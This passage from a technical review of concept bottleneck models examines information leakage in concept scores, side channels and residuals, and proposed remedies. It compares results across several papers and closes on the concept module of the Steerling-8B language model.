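| TabularToy | Probabilities, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.0 points |
| TabularToy | Logits, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 points |
| dSprites | Logits, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.0 points |
| dSprites | Logits, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 points |
| 3dshapes | Probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0.0 points |
| 3dshapes | Probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 67.4 points |

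The last two models made essentially no errors on concepts or the task. But when given the correct concepts, one kept its accuracy while the other's fell to about 33%. Ordinary accuracy tests could not have distinguished them, but CTL and ICL identified the leakier model in every pair.

Across a larger set of models, the correlation between CTL and the shortfall ranged from 0.54 to 0.84 on six versions of the datasets and was statistically significant at the 5% level on five. ICL predicted the shortfall slightly less well, with significant correlations on four. Both measures were close to zero for *hard* models, which pass only 0 or 1 to the head and which the researchers trained without the task. The Oracle Impurity Score, an older measure, was about as high for these models as for leaky ones.

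However, a model that responds well to corrections may still have leakage. A score may carry extra information that the head doesn't use, or other concept scores may supply the information that a correction removes.

### Corrections that change nothing

Correcting a concept score can change the model's answer about the concept and also erase any other information the score carried. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects by "correcting" models with their own answers. If a model gave a concept a score of 0.7, its answer was "present", so the researchers replaced the score with the standard value for "present".

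Their main test was a synthetic task with pictures of two types of robot, which differ in features such as head shape and antennae. One of the models was a *label-free* concept bottleneck, which uses CLIP's matches between images and descriptions in place of human labels. Developers fit its concept layer on a frozen image network, then fit a head to the continuous scores, in much the same order as in the experiment with the 4s and 5s.

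The researchers tried three lists of concepts for this model. The first came from the robots' actual features, the second from a language model, and the third from CLIP, which selected single words. The figures are changes in accuracy on the robots that the researchers chose for correction.

| Concepts | Using the model's own answers | Using the true answers |
|---|---|---|
| Actual features, labelled by CLIP | −11.3 points | −14.7 points |
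| Written by a language model | −7.8 points | −7.8 points |
| Single words selected by CLIP | −5.2 points | −5.2 points |

Replacing the model's concept scores with its own answers hurt performance about as much as replacing them with the true answers. Most of the harm therefore came from replacing the scores, not from any disagreement about the concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that the model relied on leaked information.

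Part of the drop could occur because the standard values for "present" and "absent" are unusually high and low scores, and a head may respond badly to many extreme scores at once even if none of them leaked. Researchers could separate the two explanations by shuffling the scores, giving each striped bird the stripe score of another striped bird and each plain bird that of another plain bird. The concept would stay correct and the range of scores would stay the same, so any fall in accuracy would have to come from losing the extra information. In the four-score example, this shuffle would reduce accuracy from 100% to 50%. It would have no effect on a hard model with correct concepts, because all its striped birds have the same score.

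The same problem appeared with real photographs. On 25 bird species, correcting every concept reduced a label-free model's accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5% but raised the accuracy of a model trained on human labels from 39.6% to 70.6%. This comparison comes from one run, and some of the drop may be because the concepts mean something different in CLIP than they did to the human annotators.

### How common leakage is in recent models

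*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) measured CTL in six kinds of concept model on three collections of photographs. The three hard models had almost no leakage on any collection. The three *soft* models, which pass continuous values to the head, leaked more, especially on the two collections whose concepts are common parts such as "head" and "tail".

One of those collections, PartImageNet, has 158 classes but only 40 concepts. A classifier that received the true concept labels was right about 12% of the time, and the hard models were right 9% to 10% of the time. The simplest soft model reached 71%, with a concept accuracy of 99%, compared with 77% for an ordinary network without concepts. Since the true labels alone gave only about 12%, most of the soft model's success must have come from information that the labels don't contain.

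Alshami and colleagues suggest that high concept accuracy probably limits how much a soft model can leak. The four-score example shows that it doesn't have to, and this model gained 59 points over the true labels despite its high concept accuracy. CTL can also be small when total leakage is large, because it is an average over concepts. If 40 scores each provided a different fortieth of the information needed to identify the class, and the labels provided none, CTL would be 0.025.

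On the 200 bird species, by contrast, soft scores gave no clear advantage. The simplest soft model was 70% accurate, and the hard models 72% to 73%. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) also reports little difference between standard soft and hard models on the birds (67.5% and 67.3%) and on CIFAR-100, a collection of everyday objects and animals with 892 concepts (39.3% and 38.0%). The bird data have 112 concepts, which together come close to identifying each species, so extra information adds little. This may also be why changing the weight of the concept loss barely affected leakage on the birds, while a higher weight steadily reduced it on PartImageNet.

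Park proposes a hard model that learns which concepts tend to occur together, and reports that it doesn't leak. It was 72.4% accurate on the birds, better than the standard soft model, so avoiding soft scores doesn't always reduce accuracy when the concepts are adequate.

### Low leakage in a model that ignores its concepts

Skirzyński and colleagues also measured leakage in four models on the robot task. The concept list was incomplete because it included the six foot shapes in the training images but not the four others in the test. The leakage figures come from one run each, and the accuracies are averages over ten runs.

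| Model | What it predicts the robot's type from | CTL | ICL | Accuracy before corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | Concept values | 0.052 | 0.012 | 77.6% |
| CEM | A vector for each concept | 0.098 | 0.024 | 85.8% |
| ProbCBM | A randomly sampled vector for each concept | 0.108 | 0.041 | 86.1% |
| ECBM | The image, until someone corrects a concept | 0.002 | 0.000 | 74.0% |

The CBM's concept scores had some leakage even though its concept predictor never trained on the robots' types, which fits what Mahinpei and colleagues found. But the CBM's head had trained on true yes-or-no labels, and it made no use of the extra information. Replacing the scores with the predictor's own yes-or-no answers changed the CBM's accuracy by 0.0 points.

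ECBM had by far the lowest leakage because it could predict a robot's type directly from the image, not because its predictions followed its concepts. Putting information about the type into the concept scores would have done little to improve its predictions during training. Leakage measures cover only the concept scores, so they don't detect information that reaches the prediction by another path. A model with perfect concept scores would have a CTL and ICL of 0 even if its predictions didn't use those scores at all.

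The difference appeared when the researchers made corrections. After the first correction, ECBM stops predicting from the image and uses its concepts. When the corrections were ECBM's own answers, its accuracy on the corrected robots fell by 6.0 points with this list of concepts and by 44.5 points with CLIP's concept labels.

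## Whether leakage can be removed, and whether it should be

The simplest way to stop leakage is to discard the part of each score that carries it. Hard models do this by passing only 0 or 1 to the head. In the four-score example, 0.1 and 0.3 both become 0, while 0.7 and 0.9 both become 1. The head can no longer distinguish the two species, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, the highest possible from stripes alone. If a stripe value was already right, correcting it no longer changes the prediction.

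Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a slightly different version. They train the concept predictor and the head separately on the true labels. To classify a photograph, the model draws 200 random sets of yes-or-no concepts from the predicted probabilities, runs the head on each set and averages the answers. A stripe score of 0.9 produces "present" in about nine draws out of ten, so the average can still depend on the exact score. This does no harm in the four-score example, because a head trained on true labels gives each species a probability of one half with or without stripes. But if a developer later retrained the head on the averaged output, it could recover a little of the information about species that plain rounding would remove.

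Either way, only the head's input is free of leakage. Almudévar and colleagues looked at two hard models' scores before conversion to 0 or 1 and found roughly as much extra information in them as in an ordinary soft model. A developer who connects a new head to those scores would bring the leakage back.

### Letting concepts depend on one another

Hard models are often less accurate than soft ones, partly because the concept list is incomplete. Havasi and colleagues identify another cause in the way most models predict each concept separately. Suppose every animal in a collection has either fur or scales but never both, and a blurred photograph gives each a probability of 0.5. Drawing the two concepts separately produces both fur and scales a quarter of the time and neither a quarter of the time, so half the draws describe an animal that can't be in the collection. A soft head can learn that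 two scores of 0.5 mean "one or the other", but a hard head never receives those scores.

Their *autoregressive* model predicts the concepts in order, and each prediction takes the earlier ones into account:

p(c | x) = Π p(c_k | x, c_1, …, c_{k−1}).

Once a draw includes fur, the probability of scales falls to nearly zero. A correction must also affect concepts drawn earlier, since someone may set "scales" to "present" after the model has drawn "fur". The model therefore weights each draw by the probability it gave to the corrected value, so draws with fur get almost no weight.

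The table compares these models on the bird photographs and on a hospital task, in which they use 22 concepts such as "severe fever" to predict a warning score from 0 to 15. Concept accuracy here is the share of cases in which the model gets every concept right.

| Model | Hospital concepts | Hospital task | Bird concepts | Bird species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 38.7% | 48.0% | 47.7% | 75.4% |
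| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The soft model with the lowest λ classified 82.1% of the birds correctly but got all 112 concepts right on only 0.1% of the photographs. Correcting concepts improved the hard models but made the sequential and joint soft models worse.

The bird results overstate the hard models' advantage, though, because those models had a larger head than the soft models and trained for 150 to 200 passes through the data instead of 60. A soft model with an independently trained concept predictor scored 48.1% on the bird concepts. Its predictor had the same objective as the hard model's, so the 20-point gap between them probably comes from the training settings. The hospital comparison is fairer because all the models trained for 20 passes with the same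 kind of head. Adding dependence raised the hard model's accuracy from 46.6% to 48.5%, slightly above the soft models.

Modelling dependence between concepts could in principle create a new way for information to leak. Park tested this by shuffling the concept labels and retraining. This made the concepts meaningless, so any accuracy above chance had to come from leakage. An ordinary hard model and Park's own model, which learns which concepts occur together, stayed at or near chance. Another model with dependent concepts reached 5% on CIFAR-100, where chance is 1%. A label-free model with continuous scores remained almost as accurate as it was with the real labels.

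### Penalising everything except the concept

Almudévar and colleagues clean the scores themselves. Their *minimal* concept bottleneck model adds a third term to the joint loss:

L = L_Y + β Σ L_C,j + γ Σ (z_j − t_j)².

Here z_j is the raw score for concept j, and t_j is a fixed target, 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. β and γ set the strength of the two concept terms. The new term comes from an upper bound on I(Z_j; X | C_j), the information a score carries about the photograph beyond the concept's label. That information is zero if every striped bird gets the same score and every plain bird gets the same score.

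In the four-score example, the raw scores are −2.20, −0.85, 0.85 and 2.20, and their average squared distance from the targets is about 2.6. Moving both plain birds to −3 and both striped birds to 3 removes the penalty, along with the information about species. The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every raw score during training. As described earlier, a heavier concept loss can simply push the leaking scores closer together, but with the noise, the head can't reliably detect a small gap between them.

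To test the method, Almudévar and colleagues left out some of the concepts each task needed. In MPI3D, a collection of synthetic pictures, the task was to name an object's shape, and the missing factor was its horizontal position. They measured leakage as the share of uncertainty about the missing factors that the scores remove beyond what the true concept labels remove.

| Collection | Measure | Ordinary model | Low γ | Medium γ | High γ |
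|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | Leakage | 28.1% | 10.7% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| MPI3D | Task accuracy | 99.9% | 92.7% | 46.0% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | Leakage | 18.1% | 2.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Shapes3D | Task accuracy | 100% | 100% | 32.2% | 30.1% |
| Birds | Leakage | 3.8% | 3.4% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Birds | Task accuracy | 77.6% | 78.3% | 77.4% | 73.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Leakage | 18.5% | 18.0% | 18.1% | 17.6% |
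| CIFAR-10 | Task accuracy | 73.8% | 72.4% | 70.8% | 70.5% |

On the two synthetic collections, the strongest penalty removed all measurable leakage and reduced accuracy to about that of a hard model. But a small measured leak can determine most of a model's answers. In the intermediate results on Shapes3D, leakage of only 2.5% was enough for perfect accuracy, although hard models reached only about 30% on the same task.

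The penalty had little effect on CIFAR-10. Almudévar and colleagues suggest that such varied images need a more capable encoder. Concept errors probably contribute too. The model predicted 85% of the concepts correctly, so a typical picture had around ten wrong values out of 64. A wrong value depends on something in the picture other than the true concept, so the pattern of errors can carry information. The penalty can only remove that information by making the concept predictor more accurate.

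The penalty also removed information that the task didn't need. In Shapes3D, an ordinary model's scores reduced the uncertainty about an object's orientation, which was irrelevant to the task, by 20.6%. The minimal model's scores didn't reduce it at all, even with the weakest penalty. This could matter a great deal for retraining, since a new head may be able to use information that was useless for the old task.

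Corrections also become simpler, because a person can set a score to 3 or −3, the target values from training, instead of choosing a percentile. On real photographs, correcting several concepts sometimes increased an ordinary model's errors. Minimal models with a low or medium γ generally gained the most from correcting some of the concepts. On an animal dataset that already had little leakage, all the methods did about equally well.

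### Penalising all information about the photograph

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, propose adding a broader penalty, βI(X; C), to the loss. I(X; C) is all the information the concept layer holds about the photograph, including information about the concepts themselves. They set β to 0.5 in their main experiments.

The four-score example shows why this may not be enough. The score carries one bit about stripes and one about species. Compared with an ordinary stripe unit, the leaking unit adds 0.126 to the concept loss and 0.347 to the penalty (half a bit, in natural-log units like the other losses). But it cuts the species loss by 0.693, so the total still falls by 0.22. If the concept and species losses have equal weight, the ordinary unit has the lower total only when β exceeds about 0.82.

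The penalty improved most of the models on the bird data. A jointly trained soft model's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.6%, and its leakage, measured by the Oracle Impurity Score, fell from 4.69 to 2.00. But without the penalty, a hard model scored nearly as high as the soft one, at 4.31, which is another sign that this measure barely separates leaky models from hard ones.

There is also some doubt about why the method works. Galliamov and colleagues estimated how much information each concept layer held about the input, and in some cases ordinary models held less than penalised ones. They argue that ordinary models compress the input too much and lose useful information. Even if they are right, the improvement can't always come from reducing the quantity that the penalty targets. Their comparison of six values of β was inconclusive.

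### Why many concepts can make the names irrelevant

The number of concepts matters too, especially in label-free models, which score each written concept by comparing its *embedding* with the photograph's. An embedding is the list of numbers that a model such as CLIP produces for an image or a piece of text. If z is the photograph's embedding and each row of a matrix C is a concept's embedding, the scores are s = Cz.

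Wang and Paschke (2026) state in *Concept Flow Models* that random concept vectors preserve the separation between classes with high probability once their number is proportional to d, the length of the embedding. With exactly d random vectors, the matrix C they form is almost certainly invertible. For any linear classifier w on the embedding z, the head can then apply the weights v = (Cᵀ)⁻¹w to the concept scores s. Since v·s = w·z, the head gives the same answers as a classifier that never used concepts.

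To test this, Wang and Paschke made "concepts" by joining up to five words picked at random from an English word list. CLIP's embedding had 512 dimensions. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, 8 random phrases gave an accuracy of 63.5%, 64 gave 89.8% and 512 gave 92.6%. A linear classifier on the embedding itself scored 94.6%. On ImageNet, 1,000 random phrases scored 72.8%, 1,000 phrases written by a language model scored 72.9% and the linear classifier scored 73.0%.

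High accuracy in a wide bottleneck is therefore no evidence that the concepts' names matter. Freezing the encoder doesn't help, since CLIP was frozen throughout these experiments. A developer who refits the head for new classes can get almost any linear classifier that the embedding allows, whatever the concepts are called. Rounding the concept scores would destroy the exact inverse, but Mahinpei and colleagues showed in their random-plane experiment that enough yes-or-no labels are useful even when the concepts are meaningless.

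Wang and Paschke replace the single wide layer with a tree of small ones. One node might separate animals from vehicles, and a later one cats from dogs. Each node has its own concepts, and the probability of a class is the product of the probabilities along its path. Because nodes can't share concepts, they argue that a tree with m nodes needs about m times as many random concepts as a single wide layer.

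With 64 random phrases in total, a tree with four nodes scored 76.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 89.8% for the flat layer. With 512, the scores were much closer, at 90.4% for the tree and 92.6% for the flat layer, so a tree limits the use of random concepts only when each node has few of them.

Meaningful concepts helped the tree much more than a comparable flat model. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 60, they raised the tree's accuracy from 76.5% to 91.6% and the flat model's from 89.2% to 90.9%. But the tree's meaningful concepts had also been selected for how well they distinguish classes. When Wang and Paschke picked meaningful concepts at random instead, the tree scored 81.3%. Most of the tree's 15-point gain therefore seems to come from selection, and a fairer test would select random phrases the same way.

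A tree can also use the wrong concepts and still reach the right answer. One tree correctly identified a photograph of a weightlifter performing a "clean and jerk", but one of the most active concepts on the way to that answer was "child-sized cleaning tool".

### The case for keeping some leakage

All these remedies assume that leakage is a fault. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that this assumption makes concept models impractical. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. If the photograph contains information about the answer that the concepts lack, a model that uses only the concepts has to ignore it. Users will then choose a more accurate model without concepts. On this view, the choice is between a partial explanation from an accurate model and a partial explanation from an inaccurate one.

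The proposal would allow only *benign* leakage. Each concept's representation should have one part that stands for the concept and a separate remainder that supplies any information the task needs but the concepts lack. Correcting a concept should change only the first part. In the four-score example, one unit would output 0 or 1 for stripes and another would carry the species, so a birdwatcher could correct the stripes without erasing the information about species.

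To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that measures task error after setting every concept to its true value:

L_int = average of L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y).

Since the head already has the correct concepts in this calculation, the remainder can reduce the loss only by supplying other information. The paper proves that minimising L_int maximises the useful information in the remainder, but the proof assumes that the concept and the remainder are already separate. The argument that training will separate them relies on the hypothesis that networks tend to learn the simpler of two equally good solutions.

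In the main experiment, the model had only 22 of the 112 bird concepts, plus 500 unlabelled units. Trained with the L_int loss, it was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model that used only the concepts. It predicted the concepts almost as well as that model, and its accuracy rose when someone corrected those predictions. Without L_int, corrections hardly helped. The same loss also worked on four other datasets for models in which corrections leave the remainder intact.

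Espinosa Zarlenga also compared how the two models used their concepts. For each species, the paper listed the five units with the largest weights in each head. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five, about as many as two concept-only models that started from different random weights (4.45). Without L_int, the overlap was 2.01. The pattern held for lists of other lengths.

### How far the defence answers the critics

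These results refute the claim that leakage always spoils corrections. Corrections can still hurt a leaky model if the same score carries both the concept and the extra information, because overwriting the score removes the extra information. On an animal dataset with only 9 of its 85 concepts, jointly trained models of this kind beat the concept-only model before any corrections, but their accuracy fell when corrections began.

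The corrections also favoured the model because, in both training and testing, they matched the photograph and so agreed with whatever the unlabelled units contained. L_int never trains the model to handle a conflict between corrected concepts and unlabelled units, such as when a person sets "striped wing" to "absent" on a striped bird to see whether the answer depends on stripes.

The weight comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. It counts how many units appear on both lists but doesn't measure the combined effect of the 500 unlabelled units, which could be large even if each weight is small. A unit's influence also depends on the size of its activation, and nothing limited the activations of the unlabelled units. The 26-point accuracy gain suggests that those units determined many of the answers.

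On interpretability, Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either if its concepts are incomplete. But Espinosa Zarlenga seems to confuse the prediction with the correct answer. A hard model with too few concepts will often be wrong, yet someone who knows its concept values and its head can reconstruct exactly how it reached its answer. They can't do this for the model with 500 unlabelled units.

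Critics also worry that leaked information may be a *shortcut*, a pattern that holds in the training data but fails elsewhere, such as a species appearing against a typical background. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts the concern as legitimate but sets it aside because all neural networks have the problem. It may be the most important objection for a model that developers will retrain on new data.

The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Almudévar and colleagues propose, as future work, adding an unlabelled component to hold task information that the concepts lack. Like the other side's proposal, this would keep the named scores free of leakage while letting the head use other information as well. The remaining dispute is whether a prediction that relies on the unlabelled part still counts as explained.

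### What happens to the remedies in retraining

The experiments above used models trained once, on a single task. They didn't test whether a remedy still works after the same model is trained further on new data, so that has to be inferred from the remedy's mechanism.

Rounding limits each concept to one bit, but it doesn't determine what that bit means. Eight yes-or-no values are enough to distinguish 200 species, and the bird models have 112. If the encoder trains on new species without concept labels, it could change what entire concepts represent, and the head would receive binary values that no longer match their concept names.

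The minimal model's targets suit retraining better than ICICLE's, because they stay at 3 and −3 however often the model trains, while ICICLE's can drift with the model. But the minimal model's penalty and L_int both need a concept label for every new photograph. Galliamov's penalty doesn't need labels, but it limits only the amount of information in the concept layer, not its meaning.

*Tree of Concepts* (2026) describes a design for medical data that avoids the shortage of labels. Its concepts are the leaves of a fixed decision tree, so the tree can label each new patient's record. A neural network learns to predict the leaf, and a separate head predicts the medical outcome from it. Developers can update the head when the relationship between concepts and outcomes changes. By default, the head receives a probability for every leaf, which could allow the kind of leakage that Mahinpei and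 colleagues found with a frozen predictor. A hard option gives the head only the most probable leaf.

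## How predictions bypass the concept layer

The 500 unlabelled units in Espinosa Zarlenga's bird model form a side channel around the named concepts. Designers add side channels, which many papers call residuals, mainly because the named concepts rarely contain enough information for the task.

In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), a concept model called CREAM sorts pictures of clothing into ten classes, using eight broad categories such as "tops" and "shoes" as its concepts. T-shirts, pullovers and shirts are all tops, so a head that receives the true categories classifies only 60% of pictures correctly. CREAM scored 57.1% without a side channel and 92.4% with one, almost the same as an ordinary network (92.7%).

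A side channel can also help when the concepts are sufficient but the head is too simple to combine them. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) gives the example of a task whose answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear head can't compute this from the two concept values. But if one side-channel unit stands for "the first without the second" and another for "the second without the first", the head only has to add them. The side channel then puts the concepts in a form the head can use, without adding new information.

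### Two paths for one fact

A side channel can also simply repeat what the concepts already provide. Suppose species A always has striped wings, species B never does, and the two are equally common. The concept unit c outputs 1 for a striped wing and 0 for a plain one, and a side-channel unit z happens to do the same. The head computes

score = a·c + b·z − 2

and chooses species A if the score is positive. Whenever a + b = 4, striped birds score 2 and plain birds score −2, so the predictions and the task loss are the same however the head divides the weight.

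The division matters when someone makes a correction. Suppose the encoder misses the stripes on one bird, so both units output 0, and a birdwatcher sets c to 1.

| Weight on concept (a) | Weight on side channel (b) | Score before correction | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 0 | 4 | −2 | −2 |

Training can favour the side channel even though the loss doesn't, because each update to a weight is proportional to its input. Concept labels keep c between 0 and 1, but nothing limits z. If z is 3 for a striped wing, b grows three times as fast as a. If both weights start at zero, a is 0.4 and b is 1.2 when a + 3b reaches 4, so the side channel supplies 3.6 of the 4 points. Correcting c then raises the score only from −2 to −1.6. The usual penalty on large weights doesn't help, because this split also minimises a² + b² for the same total.

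Freezing the concept unit could make the problem worse during retraining. If a developer adds species that the frozen concepts can't tell apart, only the side channel can learn to separate them. The head should then come to rely more on the side channel, even though the concept values would be as accurate as before.

### Swapping one path at a time

In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) tested whether a head uses the concepts or the residual. They trained each head on the true concept labels together with a residual. They also blocked task errors from reaching the concept predictor, so that training on the task would not push extra information into the concept scores.

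They then replaced the trained models' predicted concepts with the true ones, replaced them with the concepts predicted for another image chosen at random, or replaced the residual with random values. The table gives accuracy on the 200 bird species.

| Model | Unchanged | True concepts | Random concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No residual | 75% | 99% | 2% | – |
| Plain residual | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
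| Correlation penalty | 79% | 94% | 61% | 16% |
| Whitening | 79% | 96% | 60% | 22% |
| Mutual-information penalty | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |

The true bird concepts identify 99% of the species, so a residual can add almost nothing. Yet the model with a plain residual was still 75% accurate when it was given another bird's concepts. Its residual duplicated nearly all the information in the concepts, and the head relied mostly on that copy.

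Replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones would not have revealed this bypass, because doing so still raised accuracy from 79% to 93%. A small weight on the concepts is probably enough to decide between two species with similar scores, but not enough to outweigh a residual that strongly favours one of them.

The last three rows show attempts to stop the repetition. The correlation penalty and whitening, which rescales the values so that they are uncorrelated, remove only linear relationships between the concepts and the residual. The mutual-information penalty, which penalizes relationships of any kind, worked best but lowered ordinary accuracy by three points.

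The penalty also worked on CIFAR-100, where the only concepts were 20 broad groups of five classes each. The model trained with it was 60% accurate normally and 83% when given the true groups. Random groups reduced its accuracy to 8%, and a random residual reduced it to 11%, the same as a model with no residual. The head was therefore taking the group from the concepts and using the residual to choose among the five classes. All the other models with residuals stayed at 59% accuracy when given random groups.

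Debot and Marra argue that this kind of separation isn't enough. A residual that shares no information with the concepts can still determine much of the answer, as it does in the CIFAR-100 model. They propose measuring how often the answer changes when the side channel is disabled. Their *Sidechannel Independence Score* (SIS) is

SIS = share of inputs x for which y_x = ȳ_x,

where y_x is the model's normal answer and ȳ_x is its answer when the side channel has a value that doesn't depend on x, such as its average over the training data. A score of 100% means that disabling the side channel never changes the answer. With 1,000 test images, the bound they use puts the true score within about 4.3 points of the measured one, with 95% confidence. (Their own worked example gives 2 points, which is too narrow.)

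The study tested five designs on celebrity photographs and on a task that requires adding two handwritten digits. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on the digit task, where the concepts give each digit's value and some of the heads were flexible enough to add them without help. Leakage inside the concept scores can't explain the result, because every model rounded its concepts to 0 or 1.

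However, a high SIS doesn't rule out heavy use of the side channel, because SIS measures whether the concepts could produce the same answers on their own. In the stripes example with a = 0.4 and b = 1.2, fixing z at its average of 1.5 gives striped birds a score of 0.2 and plain birds a score of −0.2. Every answer stays the same, so SIS is 100%, although z normally supplies 90% of the difference between the scores. The random-concept test would detect this problem because it measures whether the concepts can change the answers when they conflict with the side channel. A striped bird with c set to 0 still scores 1.6 and remains in species A.

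### Training the head to use its concepts

Debot and Marra also turn their score into a penalty that grows with the difference between the model's predictions with and without the side channel. The penalty compares probabilities instead of final answers, so it would detect the hidden reliance in the stripes example, where disabling z lowers the probability of species A for a striped bird from 0.88 to 0.55.

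When a linear head predicted whether a face was labelled "young", the penalty moved its largest weights from unlabelled units to concepts such as gray hair. Accuracy was 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. But a linear head can't compute the digit sums from the concepts, and on that task the penalty produced either an accurate model that depended entirely on its side channel or an inaccurate one that used its concepts.

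Kalampalikis and colleagues instead drop the whole side channel at random during training, with probability p. On those steps, only the weight on the concepts can reduce the error, so the head can't leave that weight near zero. They measure the result with *Concept Channel Importance*,

CCI = φ_c / (φ_c + φ_y),

where φ_c and φ_y are the importance of the concepts and of the side channel. Each is the average amount by which adding that path improves the model's predictions, whether it is added first or second. A CCI of 1 means that all the improvement comes from the concepts, and Kalampalikis and colleagues recommend keeping it above 0.5.

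Models with almost no dropout fell below that threshold. A dropout rate of about 0.8 worked well in most of their experiments. Models with a higher CCI gained more from corrections. When the researchers removed concepts from the bird data, a model with a dropout rate of 0.8 stayed above 0.5 with only about a tenth of the concepts left. A model with a rate of 0.1 fell below 0.5 once about 40% of the concepts had been removed.

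Some evidence also suggests that CREAM's side channel adds information the concepts lack instead of repeating them. On the clothing pictures, its values hardly varied for trousers and dresses, which the categories already identify, but varied a lot for T-shirts and shirts. Still, a CCI just above 0.5 means that almost half of the measured importance belongs to unlabelled values.

Dropout trains the head to predict without the side channel, but it doesn't penalize the head for using the side channel when it is present. In Debot and Marra's comparison on the celebrity photographs, dropout raised SIS less than their direct penalty did.

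### Making corrections reach the side channel

In the methods so far, correcting a concept leaves the side channel at its old value. If the encoder missed the stripes, the side channel still carries the mistake. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* by Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) links the two paths so that a correction changes both. For each photograph, the network predicts the average score of every concept and residual, and how strongly they vary together. When someone sets the concept scores to z_c, the average residual scores change from μ_r to

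μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z_c − μ_c),

where μ_c is the predicted concept scores, Σ_cc describes how the concepts vary together, and Σ_rc describes how the residuals vary with the concepts.

For example, suppose the network gives both the stripe concept and one residual an average score of −1. If the concept has a variance of 1 and its covariance with the residual is 0.8, raising the concept's score from −1 to 2 raises the residual's average by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, to 1.4. Both scores now indicate stripes. If the covariance were 0, the residual's average would stay at −1.

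With only 22 of the 112 bird concepts, the model with residuals was 68.2% accurate, compared with 49.0% for a similar model without them. Correcting every concept raised its accuracy above 90%, while a linear head given only the true concepts reached 84.9%.

The link between the paths was not always enough to make a model respond to corrections. Marcou and colleagues also train with Espinosa Zarlenga's loss on corrected concepts. Without this loss, a model with 20 residuals still responded to corrections, but one with 500 hardly responded, even though its residuals were linked to its concepts in the same way. With the loss, models of both sizes responded well. Retraining on photographs without concept labels would rule out this loss and could also change the learned covariances.

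### Steerling-8B's three-part sum

The largest test of a side channel so far is in Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), at the company Guide Labs, describe it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. It generates text by filling in masked words, 64 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. A separate annotator model labelled its training text with more than 33,000 named concepts, from broad topics to tones of voice.

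Steerling's concept module sits between the transformer and the output layer. It splits the transformer's final activation h, the hidden state, into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε.

The first part, k̂, is the sum of the vectors for the named, or "known", concepts, each multiplied by an activation between 0 and 1. The second, û, is the same kind of sum for about three times as many "unknown" concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual ε is whatever remains, h − k̂ − û, so the three parts add up exactly to the original hidden state, h.

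Because the output layer is linear, each possible next token's score also splits exactly into three parts. Suppose h is (3, 1) and one token's output weights are (2, 1), so its score is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. If k̂ is (1, 0), û is (1.5, 0.5) and ε is (0.5, 0.5), they contribute 2, 3.5 and 1.5 to that score.

The split would be just as exact if the known concepts were meaningless, because ε would make up the difference. Unlike a strict concept bottleneck, the module doesn't limit the information that reaches the output layer. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a dominant residual could leave the split "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". To prevent this, they randomly drop ε during training and train the unknown concepts to reproduce everything in h that the true known concepts leave out. They also penalise linear overlap between the known and unknown parts.

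Their measure of success, *concept contribution*, is the share of a token's score that comes from k̂ and û together, ignoring signs. In the example, it is 5.5/7, or 0.79, but the known concepts account for only 2/7, or 0.29. The unknown concepts have no human labels, so for anyone who wants an explanation in named concepts, û is also a side channel. Concept contribution could be high mostly because û has learned to copy what would otherwise be in ε.

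Madsen and colleagues also tried removing the residual, ε, from a model with about 1 billion parameters. This forces concept contribution to 1, but the model lost enough ability that they kept the residual.

The researchers can also steer the model's writing towards a concept, but this is weak evidence that the model's ordinary predictions use that concept. Steering adds the concept's vector to the hidden state in several layers before the module. The addition becomes part of h, so it reaches the output whether the module assigns it to k̂, û or ε. Late in the first stage of training, some of the rarer concepts never became active in the module, however strongly the researchers added their vectors.

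### Reliance and cost as the model grows

Concept contribution rose from 0.62 to 0.85 during Steerling's first training stage. It also rose with computing power across a series of smaller models, but the two curves Madsen and colleagues fitted to this rise have different limits. The curve based on total computing power approaches 1, while the curve that treats model size and amount of training text separately levels off at 0.864. The second curve explains far more of the variation between models (88%, compared with 50%), and Steerling ended up close to its limit, at 0.876, after a second stage of training. If the second curve is right, larger models will still send roughly an eighth of each score through the residual.

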